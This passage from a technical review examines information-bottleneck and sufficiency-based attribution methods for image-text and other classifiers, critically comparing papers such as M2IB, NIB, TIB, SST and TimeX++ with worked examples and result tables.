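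The ROAR+ results depend heavily on M2IB's settings. Wang and colleagues chose the layer, β and σ² by comparing ROAR+ scores on separate pairs. For web images, the 27 combinations of these settings scored between 5.6% and 12.7%, a wider range than the gap between M2IB and the best other method in the main test.

A localisation score of 22.6% is low. If the highlighted area and the box were the same size, only about 37% of each would overlap the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that boxes are a crude standard for irregular shapes and that the model may have learned only a rough connection between X-rays and notes. If the model did learn only a rough connection, a faithful map could still score poorly, but the test can't distinguish a poor model from a poor explanation.

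M2IB passes the weight-randomisation check described for IBA. It sometimes highlights only part of an object, such as a bridge, and Wang and colleagues think CLIP may rely on just a few patterns in such cases. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that M2IB failed on the verbs "holding" and "standing", while its own gradient-based method highlighted a person's hands and legs. This evidence is only a few examples from a competing paper, but the paper also objects that M2IB's many settings make it harder to use in practice, and M2IB's own tests support that objection.

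### Adding attention to the target

*Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic, 2024) replaces M2IB's fixed target with one that depends on both inputs. Their method, CA-M2IB, adds an attention layer that compares Z with the other input's embedding and gives more weight to the parts that seem relevant. On the X-rays, localisation rose from 23.0% to 25.2% and ROAR+ from 39.5% to 43.3%. The benefit was mainly on specialised vocabulary, and Bourigault and colleagues suggest that ordinary M2IB may be better for common words.

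The extra layer makes the explanation harder to interpret. Because the target depends on Z, the optimisation could improve the fit by changing the target instead of keeping better evidence. The published formulas also build Z from the attention-weighted embedding, so the mask no longer acts on CLIP's ordinary activations. A better score may therefore apply to CLIP with the added layer rather than to CLIP itself.

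### Removing the noise and β

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) raises four objections to M2IB. Its random noise makes the maps vary between runs, and the choice of β can change them substantially. A divergence is never negative, so a map can't show evidence against a match. Finally, the scores measure how much of each activation the mask keeps, which is only indirectly related to that activation's effect on the similarity.

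Their method, NIB, uses one λ for the whole layer instead of fitting a separate value for each activation:

Z = λf + ε.

It then lets the noise shrink to zero, so Z is simply λf. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the layer goes from blank to normal. NIB multiplies each activation by the average gradient of the similarity along this path, and adds up the results at each location:

A = Σ f × ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂Z) dλ,

where S is the cosine similarity. This is the formula for integrated gradients, with a hidden layer in place of the input and zeros as the blank.

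For example, suppose three locations each have one activation equal to 1 and the later layers compute S = 0.4Z₁Z₂ − 0.1Z₃. Along the path, the gradient for Z₁ is 0.4λ, which averages 0.2, so Z₁ scores 0.2. Z₂ scores the same, and Z₃ scores −0.1. The three scores add up to 0.3, the difference between the similarity with the layer intact and with it blank. NIB can therefore show that the third location lowers the similarity, which M2IB can't.

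Zhu and colleagues use this sum to argue that NIB satisfies the sensitivity axiom, which requires the scores to correspond to changes in the output. They also claim implementation invariance, which requires two models that compute the same function to get the same scores. NIB guarantees this only for the layers after the one it examines. Two complete networks can give identical outputs but arrange the information differently in that layer, and NIB can then assign different scores to the same part of an image.

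The connection with the information bottleneck is also weak. A smaller λ lets less information through when there is noise, but without noise f can be recovered exactly from λf for any λ above zero, so halving every activation removes no information. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes NIB's total score as the mutual information lost, but NIB uses cosine similarity in place of mutual information, so the total is the similarity lost.

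### NIB's reported gains

Zhu and colleagues report average improvements of 9% on images and 58.83% on text. These figures match the average gains over M2IB in confidence drop and confidence increase across Conceptual Captions, ImageNet and Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 captioned photographs. By the same calculation, the reported 63.95% gain in speed is the average reduction in time per pair, so NIB is 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast as M2IB.

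Zhu and colleagues ran M2IB at β = 0.1 for this comparison. Their appendix also gives M2IB's results at other values of β, including 0.01. The table shows confidence drop, where lower is better.

| Input | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 | NIB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual Captions, images | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, images | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Flickr8k, images | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
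| Conceptual Captions, text | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, text | 2.60 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Flickr8k, text | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

At β = 0.01, M2IB did better than NIB on all three sets of images. Recalculating with this setting turns NIB's 9% gain on images into a loss of about 3% and reduces its gain on text to about 40%. Choosing β after seeing these results favours M2IB, but the comparison shows that NIB's advantage on images depends on β and is less robust than its advantage on text.

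The theory may not explain that advantage. NIB approximates its integral in a small number of steps, and more steps should bring the scores closer to the exact values that satisfy the axioms. But increasing the steps from 5 to 20 made the confidence drop on text worse, from 0.21 to 0.47 on Conceptual Captions and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. NIB also still requires a choice of layer, and its confidence drop on Conceptual Captions text was 0.27 with layer 9 but 1.58 with layer 5.

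### When the caption doesn't match the image

M2IB and NIB both assume that the caption describes the image. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao object that many real captions don't, and that the methods produce an explanation anyway. They cite an estimate that more than half of the clips in one large video dataset don't match their captions.

Suppose someone pairs a photograph of an empty beach with the caption "a man repairing a bicycle". M2IB still searches for activations that bring the image's embedding closer to the caption's. The map will highlight something unless the possible gain is too small to justify keeping any information. If the software then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, a faint result looks as strong as a clear one.

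Such a map can still describe CLIP accurately, since it may show which part of the beach contributes to a very low similarity. However, it is not evidence that the photograph contains a man or a bicycle. Displaying the similarity next to the map would make readers less likely to assume that it is.

Huang, Liu and Jiao analyse the problem by supposing that a hidden state S determines whether a pair matches. If φ is the share of matching pairs and Y is the other input, the fit splits into three parts:

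I(Z;Y) = φ I_match(Z;Y) + (1 − φ) I_mismatch(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y;S).

The first part is the information Z contains about Y in matching pairs, and the second is the same quantity for mismatched pairs. The third is I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y|S), the difference that not knowing S makes. Huang, Liu and Jiao argue that maximising the total also pushes Z to fit accidental patterns in the mismatched pairs.

Suppose Z and Y are single fair bits. In 75% of pairs they are equal, and in the other 25% they are independent. The first part is 0.75 bits and the second is zero. Overall, the bits agree 87.5% of the time, so I(Z;Y) is 0.46 bits and the third part is −0.29 bits. Random mismatches therefore add no pattern to fit, but they make the relationship between Z and Y less certain. The second part is positive only if the mismatched pairs have a pattern of their own, as when a website puts the same advertising slogan under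 every photograph of food.

The formula follows from the definition of the third part, so it holds for any way of sorting pairs into groups. It also describes a whole dataset, whereas M2IB fits a separate mask to each pair and leaves CLIP unchanged, so a bad caption elsewhere in the dataset can't affect the mask for a good pair. The decomposition therefore doesn't explain why the beach example is a problem for M2IB.

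### A learned variance for unreliable pairs

M2IB's Gaussian has a variance of 1 for every pair. The tempered information bottleneck (TIB), Huang, Liu and Jiao's remedy, learns the variance instead. For embeddings of length one with d dimensions, the loss for one pair becomes

(d/2) ln σ² + (1 − cos(e, g(z)))/σ² + β × divergence.

A larger σ² reduces the weight on the fit, so the mask is under less pressure to keep information. The first term prevents the variance from growing without limit. The same σ also scales the noise in the mask, so an unreliable pair gets more noise.

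With the other quantities fixed, the best σ² is proportional to 1 − cos(e, g(z)). If a matching pair has a similarity of 0.3 and a mismatched one 0.1, the best variances are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.9, so the fit for the mismatched pair is only 22% weaker. To stabilise training, TIB also multiplies the first two terms by σ^(2α), which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. This reduces the difference further and removes it at α = 1. If TIB suppresses maps for mismatched pairs much more strongly than this, either the learned variance must be far from its optimum or the louder noise must be responsible.

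A small extra network predicts the variance from the input being explained, while the other input affects it through training. Huang, Liu and Jiao found higher variances for pairs they had deliberately mismatched. They also had a language model make captions vaguer but still correct, for example by turning a bus station into a transit hub full of travellers. The variance for these pairs fell as optimisation continued, but stayed high for the mismatched pairs. This suggests the variance reflects more than how hard a caption is to match.

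The variance could also be used to flag poor explanations. When Huang, Liu and Jiao ranked pairs by variance, the pairs with low variance had better explanations, and the ranking was close to the best possible. But they didn't compare it with a ranking by CLIP's original similarity, which needs no extra training and is used elsewhere in the paper to estimate whether pairs match.

Their ablation results are mixed. Fixing the variance lowered the confidence increase score by 4.2 percentage points on correct captions and 4.1 on captions with an error, so learning the variance helped about equally by this measure. The confidence drop results fit their argument better, because fixing the variance worsened that score by 0.12 on correct captions and 0.47 on captions with an error.

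### Low overlap scores on RefCOCO

RefCOCO contains photographs, captions that refer to particular objects in them, and outlines of those objects. Huang, Liu and Jiao made two altered versions of each caption. The first omits one to three details, and the second replaces a detail with a synonym or a different detail of the same kind. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the areas above 0.5 and measured their overlap with the object as in the X-ray localisation test.

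| Method | Correct caption | Details missing | Detail replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIB | 16.26% | 14.21% | 11.83% |
| M2IB | 14.20% | 11.76% | 8.73% |
| FIxLIP | 13.82% | 11.47% | 8.55% |
| NIB | 11.96% | 9.72% | 7.08% |
| Grad-CAM | 8.89% | 7.42% | 5.36% |

TIB leads M2IB by 2.1 percentage points on correct captions and by 3.1 on captions with a replaced detail, so most of the improvement is present even when there is no mismatch to handle. The standard deviation over five runs was about 2 points for M2IB and 1 for TIB. If the runs are independent, the lead is less than two standard errors on correct captions and about three on the replaced ones.

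All these scores are low. If a map and an object cover equal areas, a score of 16.26% means that they share about 28% of that area, and 7.08% means about 13%. The 0.5 threshold may be partly responsible, because thresholding a map with one sharp peak leaves only a small region. A region that lies entirely inside the object but covers a sixth of it would score 17%. As with IBA's box scores, a faithful map may also score badly if CLIP uses the object's surroundings. The scores don't show that the maps are wrong about CLIP, only that the maps are unsuitable for locating objects.

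The altered captions are also a doubtful test of TIB's main claim. The test still treats the outline of the original object as the correct answer, even when the caption no longer describes that object, so a method that highlighted nothing in response to a false caption would score zero. This measures whether a method can find the object despite a small error in the caption, but the original complaint was that methods explain matches that don't exist. When a replacement is a synonym, the caption may also still be correct.

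### M2IB or NIB?

On RefCOCO overlap, M2IB beats NIB for all three types of caption. On other measures in the same paper, the order often changes.

| Data and measure | M2IB | NIB | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO, overlap | 14.20% | 11.96% | M2IB |
| RefCOCO images, confidence drop | 0.84 | 0.72 | NIB |
| RefCOCO images, confidence increase | 45.5% | 48.2% | NIB |
| RefCOCO text, confidence drop | 1.02 | 1.21 | M2IB |
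| RefCOCO text, confidence increase | 41.2% | 41.9% | NIB |
| Conceptual Captions text, confidence drop | 0.90 | 1.13 | M2IB |
| Conceptual Captions text, confidence increase | 37.8% | 40.5% | NIB |

NIB does better than M2IB in nine of the 14 comparisons in the main results and worse in five. Overlap measures whether a map covers the object, while confidence drop and increase measure how CLIP's confidence changes when it is given only the remaining input. NIB may pick out the regions that CLIP responds to most without covering the whole object.

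Even for the same measure, confidence drop, results differ between papers. On Conceptual Captions text, Zhu and colleagues found a drop of 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB, but Huang, Liu and Jiao found 1.13 and 0.90, which reverses the order. The original M2IB paper reported 1.06 for M2IB. The papers used different samples, and Huang, Liu and Jiao also selected tokens with a different threshold from the original test, which kept the top half. Much of NIB's reported 58.83% gain on text comes from confidence drop, so that figure may not hold under another group's version of the test.

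## What may a reader conclude from a minimal sufficient explanation?

"Sufficient" means something different in VIBI, in IBA and in logic, and a reader who confuses these meanings will conclude too much. They differ in which model has to recover the answer, which inputs the claim covers and what replaces the hidden parts of the input.

### Sufficient for which model?

VIBI's explanations are sufficient for its approximator. If the approximator reproduces a classifier's output from four patches, then those patches and the explainer's choice of them are enough for a network trained on such selections to predict the output. The classifier itself might need more patches or different ones. Even 100% fidelity wouldn't show that the contents of the patches determine the output, because the approximator may be predicting it from their positions.

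IBA mixes noise into the activations of one layer and runs the rest of the original network on the result. Schulz and colleagues report that after they fit a mask to an image, the network usually gives the target a probability close to 1. This is evidence about the model being explained, but only about how it behaves with noise in that layer.

### On average, or for this input?

Mutual information is an average over the data. If a black box always gives the same answer to the same input, the information missing from an explanation, I(X;Y|Z), is the average of −log p(y|z), where p(y|z) is the probability of the black box's answer y given the explanation z. No term is negative, so if the average is exactly zero, the explanation determines the answer for every input that can occur.

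Even if explanations leave out little information on average, some may be insufficient. Suppose they determine the black box's answer for 990 of 1,000 inputs but leave two answers equally likely for the other ten. The missing information averages only 0.01 bits per input, but someone whose case is among the ten can't tell from the explanation which of the two answers the black box gave. Similarly, VIBI's 95% fidelity with four patches means that the approximator disagreed with the black box on about one digit in 20. A user can't tell which digits unless the software also displays the approximator's answer.

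Per-sample IBA has a different limitation, because it fits its mask to one image by minimising that image's divergence and prediction loss together. The divergence is an upper bound on I(R;Z) only when averaged over images. A single fixed image has no mutual information with anything, because there is no uncertainty about it to reduce.

For example, if an activation has a Gaussian distribution across images and λ is 0.9 for all of them, the divergence is 1.81 nats for an image where the activation is at its mean and 3.43 nats where it is two standard deviations away. The average across images is 2.21 nats, just above the true mutual information of 2.20. A score of 3.43 on one map therefore describes how much that image's noisy activation differs from the reference.

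### Fixing the answer whatever the other features are

Logicians use a stricter notion that involves neither averages nor an approximator. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. Those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Formally, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the answer f(x) if

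f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.

Some researchers call these sets abductive explanations. The whole input is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are small. "Minimal" can mean either that every feature in the set is needed to keep it sufficient, or that no other sufficient set has fewer features. If a model computes "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" and all three are true, then {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal in the first sense, but only {x₁} is minimal in the second. The information bottleneck instead measures minimality in bits.

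Suppose a black box computes "x₁ or x₂", so it answers "yes" if at least one of the two inputs is true. Suppose also that both inputs are true.

| Features held fixed | Must the answer stay "yes"? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | no | no |
| x₁ | yes | yes |
| x₂ | yes | yes |
| x₁ and x₂ | yes | no |

There are two minimal sufficient reasons, and they share no feature. Neither feature is necessary, because the answer stays "yes" if only one of them is made false. A reader shown {x₁} may conclude that x₁ is enough for a "yes", but not that the black box ignored x₂ or that the answer depended on x₁.

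The same example shows how the two kinds of coverage differ. For this input, x₁ alone determines the answer. But if x₁ and x₂ are independent fair bits, an explanation that always shows x₁ provides only 0.31 of the answer's 0.81 bits of information, because the answer is equally likely to be true or false whenever x₁ is false.

A minimal sufficient explanation can leave out another reason that matters. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) distinguishes sufficient, necessary and complete reasons, and uses college admissions as an example. Suppose a college admits anyone with a high exam score or a rich home town, and an applicant has both. Her exam score is a minimal sufficient reason, and changing her home town would not change the decision. But an explanation that shows only her score hides that the college would have admitted her for her home town alone. Darwiche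 and Hirth show that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased, but in this example a reader would need to see the second reason to prove it.

Photographs with several instances of an object often have this structure. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, each dog is a sufficient reason, so a minimal explanation marks only one. IBA's map of the monkeys marked several faces. If one face was enough, that map is not minimal in the logical sense, though it may better show what the network responds to. A simple check is to cover the marked object; if the network's answer stays the same, the object wasn't necessary.

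### Allowing a small chance of a different answer

Logical sufficiency requires the decision to stay the same for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, relax this requirement. They compute the same-decision probability, which is the probability that the decision stays the same given the displayed features, when the others vary as they do in the data. This probability is 1 for a logically sufficient reason.

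They compared the two notions on the Adult census dataset, which has 11 features. The smallest logical reasons needed an average of 4.3 features (39%). Two features (18%) gave an average same-decision probability of 0.95, and a single feature gave an average of 0.88. With two features the standard deviation was 0.08, so for some people the probability was well below 0.95.

The decision alone doesn't show how confident the model is, and the same-decision probability is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore search for features that maximise the expected prediction, which is the model's average output over the possible values of the hidden features. The expected prediction sets a lower bound on the same-decision probability. For example, if an output above 0.5 means "yes", the maximum output is 1 and the expected prediction is 0.9, then the decision stays the same with a probability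 of at least (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

On images of the digits 3 and 5, they compared their method with Anchors, which tests sets of features by randomly changing the rest. The target probability for Anchors was 0.95, but its explanations averaged only 0.66. Their own method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. The comparison favours their method, because they measured the probability with the same learned model of the data that their search used. It still shows that a guarantee under one way of filling in the hidden features may fail under another.

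A high same-decision probability can also mean very little. If a fraud detector clears 99% of payments, an explanation that shows nothing has a same-decision probability of 0.99 for every cleared payment. The probability is informative only when compared with the share of all inputs that get the same decision.

### Why few methods can promise the smallest set

Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to check whether a reason is sufficient, and to find the smallest sufficient reason, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

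| Model | Checking one set | Deciding whether a set of at most k features exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron (a weighted sum with a threshold) | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
| Multilayer neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the problem's size. No one knows a fast method for the other problems. For a perceptron, it is enough to rank the features by how strongly their current values support the answer and test the top k. For a neural network, one has to search through the possible sets of features and, for each set, through the possible values of everything outside it. Σ₂ᵖ problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones because of this nested search.

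Finding the smallest sufficient set of features remains hard even if we allow a small chance of a different answer. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that this probabilistic version is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with a probability calculation. Sampling can estimate the probability, but an algorithm must still search for the set. The paper also proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Showing all d features is always within a factor of d, so such an algorithm can guarantee little better than showing everything.

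These are worst-case results, so a method may still do well on typical networks. But VIBI and IBA come with no proof that their selections are the smallest, so "minimal" is best read as the goal of training.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a practical reason for the same caution in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They compared explanation methods on six text datasets with equal computing budgets. Only their parallel local search consistently beat trying random selections and keeping the best.

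### Networks that learn to give short reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, avoid the search by training a network to output a reason with each prediction. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), runs the network twice. The first run makes a prediction and scores each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The second run keeps those features and changes the rest. The loss has one term for wrong predictions, one for predictions that change in the second run and one for the size of the reason.

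Sufficiency can be defined in three ways, depending on what happens to the hidden features. For a baseline reason, they are replaced with fixed values, such as zeros. For a probabilistic reason, they are drawn at random. A robust reason must hold under any change to them within a set distance of the original input.

The kinds of sufficiency are far from interchangeable. The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same when Bassan and colleagues applied each test to the same selections for ordinary MNIST classifiers. SIS looks for small subsets of pixels that keep the model confident, and gradient search fits a mask to the image.

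| Method | Pixels kept | Robust | Probabilistic | Baseline (zeros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

Anchors almost always selected pixels that were sufficient by the robust test. But when the other pixels were set to zero, the model kept its original answer only slightly more often than a random guess among ten digits would match it. Anyone reporting an explanation as sufficient should therefore state which test it passed.

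The robust test is less strict than it looks, because it changed each hidden pixel by at most 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the rest of the digit stays easy to recognise. If no change within that limit could alter a network's prediction, the smallest robust reason would be the empty set. Bassan and colleagues also test robustness with an attack that searches for a change that alters the prediction, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

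SST's robust reasons for MNIST contained 1.4% of the pixels, about 11, and passed the robust test 99.3% of the time. Training with that test makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which may partly explain why the reasons are so short. With random values in the hidden pixels, SST needed only about five pixels. Real MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white, which random values rarely are, so the network might distinguish the real pixels from the random ones and classify the digit from their positions. The sufficiency test wouldn't detect this encoding.

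On ImageNet, SST's reasons contained 0.46% of the pixels and passed the robust test 80.9% of the time. Anchors passed 88.9% of the time but kept 20.3% of the pixels. SST reduced accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet, but by less than 1% on film reviews and sentence pairs. SST adds almost no time to a prediction, whereas SIS took more than four minutes per ImageNet photograph. But SST trains a new network, so its reasons don't explain an existing black box.

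When Bassan and colleagues made the size penalty almost zero, SST kept about half the pixels of each digit. They think the random starting weights determined which half it kept, and that this half was probably sufficient anyway. If so, the other half might often be sufficient too, and a digit would have many sufficient reasons with little in common.

### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

Removing the displayed evidence tests whether an explanation has left out other evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, combine that test with one for sufficiency. If m(x) is the probability the model gives its original answer, r is the displayed text and x∖r is the input without it, then

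comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

In ERASER, a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score, because the displayed text alone should keep the probability high. Bang and colleagues also call their explanations comprehensive, but mean that the chunks are informative about the black box's output, which is close to ERASER's sufficiency. A VIBI explanation can therefore be comprehensive in their sense and still score zero on ERASER's comprehensiveness.

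In the "x₁ or x₂" example, suppose both inputs are true, removing an input makes it false, and the model gives "yes" a probability of either 1 or 0. Showing only x₁ gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0 because x₂ keeps the answer at "yes". Showing both inputs raises comprehensiveness to 1, but the explanation is no longer minimal. When the evidence is redundant, no explanation can be both minimal and comprehensive in ERASER's sense.

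DeYoung and colleagues also asked people to mark the text that supports each answer. The table gives results for film reviews. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of the words agrees with the marked text, and higher is better.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
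| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on it. Attention weights agreed best with people, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest affected the model most.

### Blanked inputs that the black box never saw

All these removal tests run a model on altered inputs, and a model trained only on complete reviews or photographs has learned nothing about blanked ones. In an extreme example from Hase and colleagues, someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token. The token never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the output comes largely from the model's initial weights and training settings.

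They accept that the model does give that output and that the replacement did cause the change. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about its features, and the random seed is not part of that. A sufficiency score computed from blanked inputs has the same problem.

To fix this, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of its words. This made models much more robust to blanked inputs and reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. They prefer it to a separate evaluator such as EVAL-X, which may not behave like the model being explained. As with SST, though, the model has to be trained this way before anyone can explain it.

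### Filling in the gaps in a time series

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TimeX++, a method for explaining classifiers of time series such as heart recordings. It leaves the black box unchanged and makes the altered inputs more realistic. One network gives each point in the series a probability π of being kept. A second network, the generator, produces a complete series, which the black box then classifies. Training rewards series that the black box classifies the same way as the original, that resemble real data, and that stay close to a reference made of the kept points and random background values.

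TimeX++ also avoids estimating the mutual information between the input and the kept part. It charges each point

π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)),

where r is a preset probability. This takes almost no computation, but like VIBI's compression term it concerns the mask and ignores the values at the kept points. Zheng and colleagues describe the term as penalising the mask's size and uncertainty. At r = 0.5, their default for attribution, it does neither. The charge is 0.69 nats whether a point is always kept or never kept, and zero when keeping it is a coin toss. At r = 0.1, always keeping a point costs 2.30 nats and never keeping it costs 0.11, so the charge does favour small masks.

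The tests of TimeX++ used four artificial datasets and one of heart recordings, all with known relevant points. TimeX++ had the best area under the precision-recall curve on all five when the black box was a transformer. On the heart recordings it scored 0.660, compared with 0.472 for TimeX, an earlier method.

The generated series were also mostly closer to real data than series filled with zeros, averages or random background. Their KL divergence from the original data was lower on the four artificial datasets, though on one of these the random background was closer by another measure of distance (0.009 compared with 0.078). Removing the term that matches the distribution lowered the precision-recall score from 0.891 to 0.830 on one artificial dataset, but only from 0.759 to 0.748 on another. Realistic inputs therefore explain some of the method's success, but probably not most of it.

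The generator also makes it uncertain whether the kept points are sufficient. It receives the whole series as well as the mask, so it could restore hidden evidence or add new evidence for the original answer. The black box might then give that answer partly because of what the generator supplied. The penalty for straying from the reference discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

For real datasets where the relevant points are unknown, Zheng and colleagues removed the top 10% of points and measured how well the black box still classified. When they replaced the points TimeX++ ranked highest with zeros, the black box's score on brain recordings fell to 0.355, compared with 0.454 for TimeX and 0.940 for random points. This is a strong result, but the test uses the same kind of blanking that TimeX++ was designed to avoid.

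A second version of TimeX++ looks for counterfactuals, which are edits to the series that change the black box's answer. It edits only the points in its mask. On the brain recordings, it reached the chosen answer 94.6% of the time with a mask covering 14% of the series. AB-CF, an earlier method, always succeeded but covered 79%. On the heart recordings, TimeX++ covered only 8% of the series, but its average squared change was larger than AB-CF's.

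Counterfactuals differ from sufficient reasons. In the "x₁ or x₂" example, one true input is enough for "yes", but both have to change to get "no". Zheng and colleagues present their counterfactuals as a causal check on the attributions, but a successful counterfactual doesn't confirm a separate attribution, because the counterfactual and attribution versions use different values of r and different training targets and so may select different points.

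Once trained, TimeX++ produced attributions on boiler data about 136 times as fast as integrated gradients, though training took 3 to 15 minutes per dataset split.

### Few bits, few chunks and easy reading

An explanation made of few chunks can still contain a lot of information. A 4-by-4 patch of black or white pixels is one chunk, but it can contain up to 16 bits, as many as 16 separate pixels can. In Bang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, one sentence predicted the black box's output better than five separate words. The sentence was a single chunk, but it probably contained more information than the five words, and most people would find it easier to read.

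Bassan and colleagues show two of SST's reasons for the same negative review. The first included "off" and "Don't" and was found by replacing the other words with mask tokens. The second included "really hard" and "wandering off the tv" and was found by replacing the other words at random. The second reason had to pass a harder test, and it is easier to understand because it contains whole phrases. But reasons of this kind contained half of each review on average, compared with 29% for the first kind, which is too much to summarize a review well.

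Bassan and colleagues note that researchers typically assume smaller sufficient sets are easier to interpret. Barceló and colleagues do not equate their measure of computational difficulty with human understanding, which they treat as subjective. Bang and colleagues' tests with people don't show whether smaller explanations are easier to interpret, because every method displayed the same number of chunks, five words or four patches. A direct test would vary the length of explanations for the same model and ask people to predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

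Such a test might not favour the shortest explanation. Listing x₁, or both x₁ and x₂, doesn't show that the rule is "or". Someone shown only x₁ as the reason for a "yes" may expect the answer to become "no" when x₁ is false, and someone shown both features may think that both have to be true.
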